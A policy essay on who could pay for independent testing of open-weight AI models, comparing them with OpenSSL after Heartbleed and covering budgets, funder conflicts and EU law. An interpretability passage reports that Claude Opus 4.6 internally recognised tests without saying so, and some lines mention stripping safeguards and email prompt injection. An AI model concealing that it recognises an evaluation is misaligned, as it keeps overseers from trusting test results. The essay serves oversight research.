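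The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likens open-weight models to proprietary desktop software, which people can run on their own machines without seeing the source code. It likens models that also come with their training data and code, such as GPT-NeoX from the research group EleutherAI, to open-source software. The first comparison slightly understates what open weights allow, since people can fine-tune them but cannot normally alter desktop software. But fine-tuning is a clumsy way to fix a model, because training that corrects one kind of answer can make others worse.

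Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Lindsey (December 2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was moving away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms. A complete account had proven difficult, and the company needed tools sooner to investigate misbehaviour and catch it as it happened. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had also turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Another reason Lindsey gives is that more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. This should worry anyone paying for behavioural tests, because testers may learn less from what the models write.

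In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that models are much easier to read than most of the field believes. From a preliminary audit of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the units he counted had one main job. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, though it used a different model and weaker tools. He calls his view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

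Even if Cammarata is right, someone could know what each part of a model does and still not know what the whole model will do with a strange prompt. The reviewer of OpenSSL's heartbeat code presumably understood each line and still missed the effect of a false length. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire's work, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers had also hoped to use interpretability to predict problems before anyone met them in use. testingthewaters also regrets that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with secret designs. Outsiders can test those techniques on open-weight models.

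Researchers can already read some of a model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models, one to describe a target model's internal activity in words and one to reconstruct that activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have kept much of the information. Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers also published trained versions for popular open models, so outside auditors can use them. However, they did not train the tool directly to make its descriptions truthful, and Lindsey does not consider tools of this kind reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

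People can read open-source code, but they mostly don't. At a US government meeting on software supply chains in July 2025, one participant said that nobody was really reviewing it, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026). Funding can change this, as it did when the CII paid auditors to read OpenSSL, who found flaws that no user had run into. A fund can also pay people to examine a model's internals while it answers particular prompts, which may explain a failure or reveal that the model classifies the prompt as a likely test. But it can't yet pay anyone to read the weights and report how the model would respond to untried prompts.

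### Old copies

A company that hosts a closed model can fix it for everyone at once, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone adopt an update, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Nor can the developer withdraw copies that people already have. Hosting sites can take a model down, but this mainly hinders casual users. The Linux Foundation, which argues for open release, concedes that no single developer can control released weights and that modified versions can be hard to trace.

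Defenders of open release can reply that software patches go uninstalled too, and Heartbleed is good evidence of this. Five of the 100 most popular websites were still vulnerable 22 hours after the disclosure, and none were after 48 hours. Smaller sites took longer. Among encrypted sites in the top million, the vulnerable share fell from 11.5 per cent on 9 April 2014 to 3.1 per cent on 4 June. Most of that drop came in the first two weeks, after which progress nearly stopped.

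Many operators installed the patch but did not complete the other repairs. An attacker might already have copied a site's private key, so the operator also needed to create a new key, get a new certificate for it, and revoke the old certificate. Durumeric and colleagues found that 73 per cent of the servers still vulnerable on 9 April had the patch within a month, but only 10 per cent of vulnerable sites had replaced their certificates. Of those that had, 14 per cent kept the same key, so the new certificate did not protect them. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, found that three weeks after the disclosure, operators had yet to revoke over 87 per cent of the vulnerable certificates.

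Some never installed the patch. *Heartbleed, BlueKeep and other vulnerabilities that didn't disappear* (Kopriva, 2020) reports that more than six years later, Shodan, a search engine that catalogues internet-connected devices, still listed 204,878 systems as vulnerable to Heartbleed. Shodan's results are not always current, but Kopriva checked a small sample of the listings by hand and found that most were correct.

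These figures weaken the critics' contrast but don't remove it. A patched OpenSSL did the same job as before, so an operator lost almost nothing by installing it. A new model version may answer any prompt differently, so a company that has built on the old version has to test its product again, and anyone who fine-tuned the old version has to repeat that training on the new one. Researchers also cannot scan the internet for old models as they scanned for servers vulnerable to Heartbleed.

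Someone with an unrepaired copy of a model may also not want to fix it. Heartbleed exposed a website's own secrets and its users' data, so the site's operator had good reason to install the patch, but someone who wants a model's help with a crime would rather keep the old version. Anyone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards.

Supporters and critics of open release mostly accept these facts but disagree about what to do. The Linux Foundation argues that closing models off would be the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should release weights only with credible evidence that they can keep the risks down, because nobody can undo a release. The Linux Foundation's argument is stronger for models whose capabilities attackers could get elsewhere than for models that would give attackers new capabilities.

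This makes timing important for a fund, because tests for dangerous abilities are most valuable before release. Work on faults that hurt a model's own users still helps after release, and some of it could be cheap. Three weeks after the Heartbleed disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues began contacting the operators of about 150,000 vulnerable servers. They sent the messages in two waves to compare operators who had received one with those who had not yet. The messages raised patching by 47 per cent.

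It also helped that ten networks held more than half of the vulnerable web servers. When several heavily affected networks made repairs, the vulnerable share across the internet fell from 4.6 to 2.6 per cent in a single day. If a few companies likewise host most copies of a popular open-weight model, warning them might protect many people for very little money.

### Developers with money and testers without

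Most major open-weight models come from companies that have the people and money OpenSSL lacked, so a grant to Z.ai for more testers would mostly pay for something it could already afford.

Those companies can't provide independent scrutiny of their own models. Özcan and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot verify whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, or whether the framework works. In 2025 OpenAI delayed its first open-weight language model since 2019, citing safety, and said it would test the model against its internal framework. That was a responsible step, but nobody outside the company had authority to check the result. Özcan and colleagues also report that some developers publish weights partly because they believe public scrutiny will reveal safety problems more thoroughly than internal testing can. This is close to Raymond's "many eyes" argument, and it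 has the same weakness if the developer does not know who will look.

In one respect, independent evaluation is easier to arrange for open-weight models than for closed ones. *Increased security through open source* argues that publishing code lets users hire an evaluator they choose, and lets several teams evaluate the same system independently. This argument applies almost unchanged to weights. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but while Moonshot still held the weights of Kimi K3, CAISI and UK AISI could run only some of their tests on it. However, evaluators cannot learn from the weights alone what the developer trained the model on, or what the developer's own tests found.

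Labour still matters because people who can test a model well are scarce and many of them work for AI companies. A fund could therefore have OpenSSL's old problem of money with nobody to spend it on. Hobbyists and small teams with no rich company behind them also publish altered models that other people use, and these maintainers may need help as badly as OpenSSL's did. For the big developers' models, though, the money would do more good if it went to testers who could publish without the developer's approval.

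### Ten years of one version

OpenSSL 0.9.8 came out in July 2005 and received its last update in December 2015, more than ten years later, according to Walden. Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 after about two months.

Walden counts 35 releases of OpenSSL 0.9.8, or one about every three and a half months, which is close to the pace of some model developers. But an update to an old version of OpenSSL typically changed only a small part of the code, so most of what a reviewer learned one year still applied the next. Further training can change any part of a model's behaviour, so testers cannot assume that last year's results still hold.

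Software that is supported for a long time is not always well maintained. OpenSSL still supported version 0.9.8 in 2014, partly because it had no plan for retiring old versions, and Walden counts 103 vulnerabilities that affected that version. Replacing AI models quickly could even make them safer if each new version were better and people switched to it, but people often switch slowly. DoorDash thought replacing one embedded model might take six months, and Angell and colleagues were still studying models from 2024 in 2026. Test results for a model can therefore stay useful after its developer has moved on to a newer one.

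Even so, a slow study can easily be out of date by the time it is finished. OpenSSL's audit took about ten months to start, and at its recent pace Z.ai would release about five versions in that time. Funding a test that somebody can rerun within days of each release will be useful for longer than funding a detailed report about one version. The test will also need upkeep, because developers may train on any questions that become public.

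### Which models to check

A fund for software can start by counting the programs that depend on a library. There is rarely a similar record of what depends on a model. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, and it publishes download counts. Five of its ten most downloaded models were general-purpose advanced models less than a year old, so a list based on downloads would need frequent revision. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because one download can serve all of a company's customers, while a hobbyist may download ten models and use none of them.

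It is also unclear what "critical" should mean for models. Software that is widely used tends to have more potential for harm, because a flaw in a library mostly hurts the people and companies that rely on it. But a model with few honest users can still be dangerous if it is very good at developing attacks. Benchmark scores are not a reliable guide to that danger either. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, outscored Anthropic's closed Opus 4 on combined benchmarks in July 2025. Anthropic had warned that Opus 4 might help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but the benchmarks did not measure that risk, so the scores do not show that R1 was as dangerous.

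A fund would probably do best to keep two lists. One would rank models by reliance, using the number of people they affect, the number of other models built from them and the time users would need to replace them. The other would rank models by the worst thing a user could do with them. Combining the two into a single score would hide the choice between protecting a model's users and protecting everyone else. Governments already test models for danger, so less is known about reliance. Measuring it would require asking companies which models they run. That could be inexpensive, but companies may want confidentiality before they answer.

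### What carries over

The economic argument for shared funding still holds despite most of these differences, because a good test of a model is useful to everyone who relies on that model. Anyone who runs Llama-3.1-8B can use the results of Angell and colleagues without having contributed. The tools that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released are also available to every auditor of the models those tools cover.

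The Linux Foundation takes the comparison further, arguing that AI now needs the practices that made open-source software more secure, including shared tools, open standards, transparent review and coordinated handling of vulnerabilities. It cites estimates that between 76 and 99 per cent of commercial code bases contain open-source components. Nobody has a comparable figure for open-weight models, so there is less evidence that many organisations rely on the same ones. The foundation supports companies that publish and sell open AI tools, but the practices it recommends don't depend on anyone being able to read weights. For example, two testers can agree on a format for reporting failures even if neither knows what caused them.

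Free riding should be a smaller problem for heavily customised models than it was for OpenSSL. The more a company alters its copy of a model, the less it learns from someone else's test of the original, and the more reason it has to pay for its own test. But misuse makes the problem larger. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never have used that model, and the companies that did may have lost nothing. Even if all the model's users agreed to split the cost of protecting themselves, they would have little reason to pay for protecting the hospital.

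The comparison is strongest for the software around a model, which the Linux Foundation calls the harness. This code decides what an AI agent can see and do. Auditors can read it, maintainers can patch it, and a test can show definitively whether a fix works. In the example of the model that reveals personal details once in 10,000 prompts, the company could change its software so that the model never receives details it doesn't need. This would not improve the model itself, but the model could not reveal those details.

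## Which funding models could pay for scrutiny of open weights

An organisation that routinely checked open-weight models would have four main tasks: testing new releases, retesting later versions and altered copies, checking model files and the software that runs them, and telling users what it found. Özcan and colleagues want government AI institutes to lead on testing methods, and public and philanthropic funders to pay for research on safeguards. They do not say who should pay for each of the four tasks. The answers in the table below are inferred from how each kind of funding has worked for code.

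| Funding model | Who would pay, and why | Who would choose the models | What it should buy | Who would act on findings | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium with fixed dues | Companies that use or host open models, for a say in shared tools | A board that the largest members control | Shared tests, file scanners, a common format for reports | Members, in their own products | Members avoid tests that could embarrass them |
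| Pooled fund | AI companies and the largest users, to split the cost of independent work | The fund's staff, under published rules | Retests of altered copies, software audits, engineers to triage reports | Maintainers, and whoever made the altered copy | Donors leave, or steer tests towards rivals |
| Public agency | Taxpayers, because a model can harm people who never used it | Officials with outside advisers | Tests for dangerous abilities, before release if possible | Developers, regulators and likely targets | Late budgets, or choices that follow foreign policy |
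| Sale of support or assurance | Companies that build on a model, to protect their own products | Customers | Tests of customised copies, warnings to customers | The customer | Results stay private, or buyers only want a certificate |

Annual dues suit work that never finishes. But OpenSSF has spent most of its members' dues on things that all of them can use, such as courses and signing tools, and an AI consortium would probably do the same. It could maintain a shared set of tests and agree on how to report failures. It would be badly placed to judge individual models, because some of the companies on its board would have made them.

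Checking model files would suit a consortium better, and companies already pay for some of it. According to CMS's *AI in every product*, a law firm's note on EU rules, security researchers found around 100 models on one of the largest public repositories that ran malicious code when loaded. The repository's scanning partner had reported about 350,000 unsafe or suspicious findings, though some are probably false alarms and one model can produce several. Attackers can evade the scanners, in one case just by compressing a file in an unusual format. Özcan and colleagues describe a commercial scanner, Protect AI's Guardian, that has found problems in thousands of models through its integration with Hugging Face, and they want critical public services to be able to afford such tools. These scans don't measure how a model answers its users, so they cover only one of the four tasks.

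A pooled fund seems the best fit for retesting altered copies of open models. It could keep a list of the most widely used copies, run the same tests on each, and pay someone to report the results to its maker. Like Alpha-Omega, it could also place engineers, in this case at free AI libraries, at sites that host models, and with small teams that publish popular altered copies.

Public money makes most sense for testing for dangerous abilities. A hospital that never uses AI would not join a consortium, but taxes can pay for its protection. A government may also get access before release, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. Özcan and colleagues suggest that the EU's network of model evaluators should develop methods for open-weight models, so that closed models do not face strict tests while similar open ones get very little testing. An agency could also buy tests the way Germany buys maintenance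 of open-source software. A contract might require a team to test every new version of a model for two years and publish each result within a month. Each retest would then have a deadline and someone responsible for it, neither of which CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 provided.

Companies such as Airbnb run customised copies of open models that nobody else has, so it makes sense for them to pay for testing those copies. OpenSSL's support contracts pay for staff who also maintain the free library. An assurance firm could do something similar by testing the original model once, publishing the result, and charging to test each customer's copy. Without such an arrangement, the firm would have good reason to share its findings only with paying customers. Warning everyone else would require public or pooled money, but it need not cost much, as the messages sent to operators of servers vulnerable to Heartbleed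 showed.

### A budget for ten people

Suppose a fund employs six testers, two people who follow up findings with developers and users, one engineer who maintains the tests, and a director. Each year it tests 12 new releases and three altered copies of each. Published figures give a rough idea of what this fund would cost.

AVERI, the institute that campaigns for independent audits, was aiming for $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder. If that lasted two years, each person would cost about $464,000 a year, including overheads. This is close to the $450,000 that 1,800 hours would cost at OpenSSL's 2014 consulting rate of $250 an hour.

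The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU's voluntary code for the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Two testers working for 20 days on each evaluation use 40 person-days. Each release needs one evaluation for misuse and another for harm to the model's own users, so 12 releases take 12 × 2 × 40 = 960 person-days. The 36 altered copies, at five days each, take another 180. Six testers who each work 220 days a year provide 1,320 person-days, which leaves 180 for surprises such as a new jailbreak.

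UK AISI estimates that one attempt by GLM-5.2 at a simulated company network costs $46 in computing, which is probably high for most tests. At that rate, a hundred attempts at each of ten such long tasks would cost $46,000. Mangal's proposed safety index allows $8,000 for computing on about twenty models, or $400 each. Ten times that, $4,000, would pay for 30,000 short answers at 13 cents each, which is enough answers to look for failures as rare as 1 in 10,000. Together, the long tasks and short answers cost $50,000 for a new release. An altered copy costs $8,600 if testers cut the attempts at each long task from 100 to 10. The fund also strips the safeguards from each new release to see the worst it can do, which costs perhaps $5,000, based on the House committees' estimate for GLM-5.3.

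The last items are four audits of AI software at $100,000 each, the higher of two estimates based on OSTIF's figures, and the same amount again to fix the problems the auditors find. Drupal's experience suggests that funding audits without repairs would just create a backlog of unfixed problems.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 × $464,286 | $4,643,000 |
| Computing for new releases | 12 × $50,000 | $600,000 |
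| Removing safeguards for worst-case tests | 12 × $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Computing for altered copies | 36 × $8,600 | $310,000 |
| Audits of AI software | 4 × $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Repairs after the audits | Same as the audits | $400,000 |
| Total | | $6,413,000 |

The fund would need 65 members paying $100,000 each. Its budget is about 3.6 times the $1.8 million a year that 18 companies pledged to the CII in 2014, unadjusted for inflation. That pledge would pay for fewer than four of the ten people and no computing.

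Salaries are by far the biggest uncertainty. If AVERI meant its $13 million to last three years, the total falls to about $4.9 million, or 49 memberships. If it meant the money to last one year, the total rises to $11.1 million, or 111 memberships. Doubling all the computing would add less than $1 million.

Companies could afford this. Alpha-Omega paid out over $7 million in 2025 with only a handful of donors. NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance has more than 120 members, and if 120 of them each paid about $53,000, they would cover the whole budget. But they may not want to, because a fund this size could test only a tiny fraction of the models on Hugging Face, and its donors would have strong views about which ones to test.

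### Funders with an interest in the results

Companies that sell closed models would benefit if the public heard mainly about faults in open ones. A fund that tested only open models could report every result accurately and still give people the impression that they are worse than closed ones.

The AI Safety Fund shows how easily a fund can lose a safeguard against commercial influence. The fund is meant to support independent evaluation of advanced models, and an outside body, the Meridian Institute, administered it at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has managed the fund directly since then. Donors such as the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation have no closed models to sell, which should help a little. There is no evidence that the change biased any grant, but a new fund should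 plan for what happens if its neutral administrator closes.

A developer that pays for tests of its own models may be tempted to hire a lenient tester, and the tester may be lenient to get the next contract. Under the EU's code, an outside evaluator counts as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A firm that got most of its income from one developer would presumably not qualify. But developers also have to give evaluators adequate resources, so money may well pass between them. A pooled fund could keep developers and evaluators apart. Several developers would pay in, and the fund's staff would assign testers to models.

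A fund for testing open-weight models should not copy Alpha-Omega's rule against funding projects that its donors govern. Under that rule, a developer could keep its models out of the tests by donating to the fund.

Governments also have conflicts of interest. In 2026, American, British and Japanese institutes published tests of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, all of which are Chinese models. One innocent explanation is that the strongest open-weight models come from China. But bad results are useful to a government considering restrictions on a rival's models, and a government that wants its own AI industry to grow may scrutinize domestic models less closely. Such bias is easier to check for in tests of open-weight models than of closed ones, because anyone with enough computing power can download the same model and repeat the test. This works only if the institutes publish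 their methods in enough detail and someone in another country repeats the tests.

Blind pooling could reduce some of these conflicts. Donors would pay into one account and could not earmark their money for a particular model, and testers would not know who had given what. With only a few large donors, though, everyone would soon guess who they were and what they had given. A donor could also leave after a bad result, so the fund should ask for several years of funding in advance.

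A fixed selection rule would probably do more. Each quarter the fund could test the two new releases that the most people rely on and the one that looks most dangerous, regardless of who made them, for a total of 12 a year. People would still argue about how to measure reliance and danger, so the fund should publish its rankings. It should also run the same tests on a few closed models to check whether a fault is specific to open ones.

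The fund should publish its plan before each test and the result within 60 days, even if donors object. It could leave out details that would help an attacker. Developers who sign the EU's code promise much less, since they publish summaries of their safety reports only where necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. These suggestions about pooling, selection and publication are inferred from how the conflicts arise and have not been tested on open weights.

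### The EU's duties on developers

Donors can stop paying whenever they like, but a law can make developers pay for tests as a condition of doing business, as the EU's AI Act already does for the most capable models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Systemic risk is, roughly, a risk that comes from the most advanced abilities and could affect the whole EU market. The law presumes it for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

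Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from this. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts models with a free and open-source licence from some of the paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission while the model is still in development.

The code of practice also requires developers to use outside evaluators, with two exceptions. One applies if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. The other applies if they search early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody qualified. Good evaluators are scarce, so developers might use the second exception often. A fund that trained evaluators would make it harder to use. The code is otherwise fairly demanding, since evaluators should get access to versions with the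 fewest safeguards, and developers must test whether their safeguards survive fine-tuning. Developers who do not sign the code must show another adequate way of complying with the Act.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For Z.ai, the €15 million figure is the greater threat, since 3 per cent of its 2025 revenue would be only about $3.2 million. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. That is many more than the ten people in the budget, but they also have to cover closed models.

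The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies are known mainly for closed models, so it is too early to say how hard the EU will press developers of open ones, especially those in China.

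Even with strict enforcement, the Act does not cover most modified copies. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original's training computing is unknown and the model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. Removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars would use far less. The resulting copy could be more dangerous than the original, but the person who made it would not have to evaluate it.

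The evaluation duty also does not apply to smaller open models. If the licence is free enough, their developers do not have to give companies that build on them the usual information about the models' abilities and limitations. The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* explains that a company that builds on a model can complain to the Commission if the provider breaks the rules, but this is little help if the rules do not apply to the provider.

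So the AI Act can pay for much of the testing at release of the most capable models for the largest risks. It does much less to support retesting altered copies or telling users what the testers found, so a voluntary fund would do best to start with those tasks.

### The EU's duties on sellers

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, places duties on companies that sell software and connected devices. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 on the law. A manufacturer that builds free software into a product must check that component with due care and ensure that the finished product complies, though it is not responsible for the component's own compliance. CMS goes further and describes the manufacturer as liable for such components as for its own software. Manufacturers must test their products regularly for as long as they support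 them, normally at least five years, and update the tests as threats change.

That comes close to a legal duty of routine scrutiny, paid for by the seller. In CMS's view, a company that builds an open-weight model into a product and sells it under its own name is a manufacturer, and faces fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover if it breaks the rules. Fine-tuning a model in an existing product is a strong sign that a company has changed the product enough to take on the same duties. By contrast, nearly all fine-tuning falls outside the AI Act.

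As of December 2026, most of this has not taken effect. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September, but the testing duties do not start until 11 December 2027.

It is also unclear how much of the testing would have to cover a model's behaviour. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, the Act defines software as the part of a system "which consists of computer code". Weights are numbers rather than instructions, so they may not count as software. The product around them does, so a seller would probably have to check whether a hidden instruction in an email could make an AI assistant leak files. Giving customers wrong information about refunds, however, is not a cybersecurity problem. The Commission may publish more guidance on how the two Acts fit together.

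The Cyber Resilience Act usually does not cover software that runs only on a company's own servers. However, remote processing can count as part of an app that people install if the app needs it for one of its functions. The Act would probably not cover a company that uses a model to summarise its support calls, but it might cover one with an AI assistant inside its app. Organisations that support free software without selling it have lighter duties as "stewards", such as keeping a documented cybersecurity policy, according to OpenSSF's *Stewards playbook*. A foundation that looks after a free AI library could well be a steward.

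Article 14 of the Act requires a manufacturer to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an actively exploited flaw. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it. If it is too slow, national response teams may tell them instead. The duty begins only once someone is exploiting the flaw, so somebody else would have to pay for warnings about flaws that testers find before anyone exploits them.

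Legal duties could also make a voluntary fund easier to finance. Suppose 200 sellers use the same free component and each spends $20,000 checking it, for a total of $4 million on much the same work. If one $400,000 assessment satisfied them all, each would pay only $2,000. Springlex's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) describes a similar arrangement under the Act, which lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes for developers, users or other third parties to assess free software. Extending the idea to open-weight models is an inference, and it would work only if the law treated them as free software or the Commission set up a similar scheme for them.

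A seller could still free ride by waiting for others to pay and then using the published assessment. To discourage this, the fund could publish its findings but give only contributors the full evidence they need for their compliance files.

Ruohonen and colleagues note that companies finding flaws in free components must tell the projects concerned, yet the EU's new schemes to help organisations follow its cybersecurity laws excluded open-source projects. Maintainers of AI software could therefore get more reports without more money to deal with them.

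### Insurers and large buyers

In theory, insurers are well placed to demand audits, and Miles Brundage of AVERI expects them to do so. Suppose an insurer covers 500 companies that use the same open-weight model, and each expects to lose $20,000 a year because of the model's faults. A $500,000 programme of tests that cut those losses by a tenth would save the insurer $1 million but any one company only $2,000, so no company would pay for it alone. At least one business with an interest in insurance, the AI Underwriting Company, supports audits by donating to AVERI.

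Insurers spent much of 2026 backing away from covering AI. In August they seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risks, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a month later the market had split, with no clear standard, and that many policies did not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and most customers had not checked whether they were still covered, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

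An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to ask whether anyone tested a model. Exclusions might still help indirectly if they push companies to buy separate AI policies from insurers that do ask. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to help the United States build an AI insurance market. If such a market grows, insurers will probably want to keep their test results from competitors, so a public body that supports the market should ask insurers to publish those results in return.

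Large buyers could act sooner. A bank has little leverage over the developer of a free model, but it can refuse to pay a supplier whose product contains one. It could require tests of the exact version in the product, repeated after every update. (Applying Brundage's idea about purchases to such suppliers is an inference.) The supplier would spread the cost across all its customers, so those with less bargaining power would also get a tested product.
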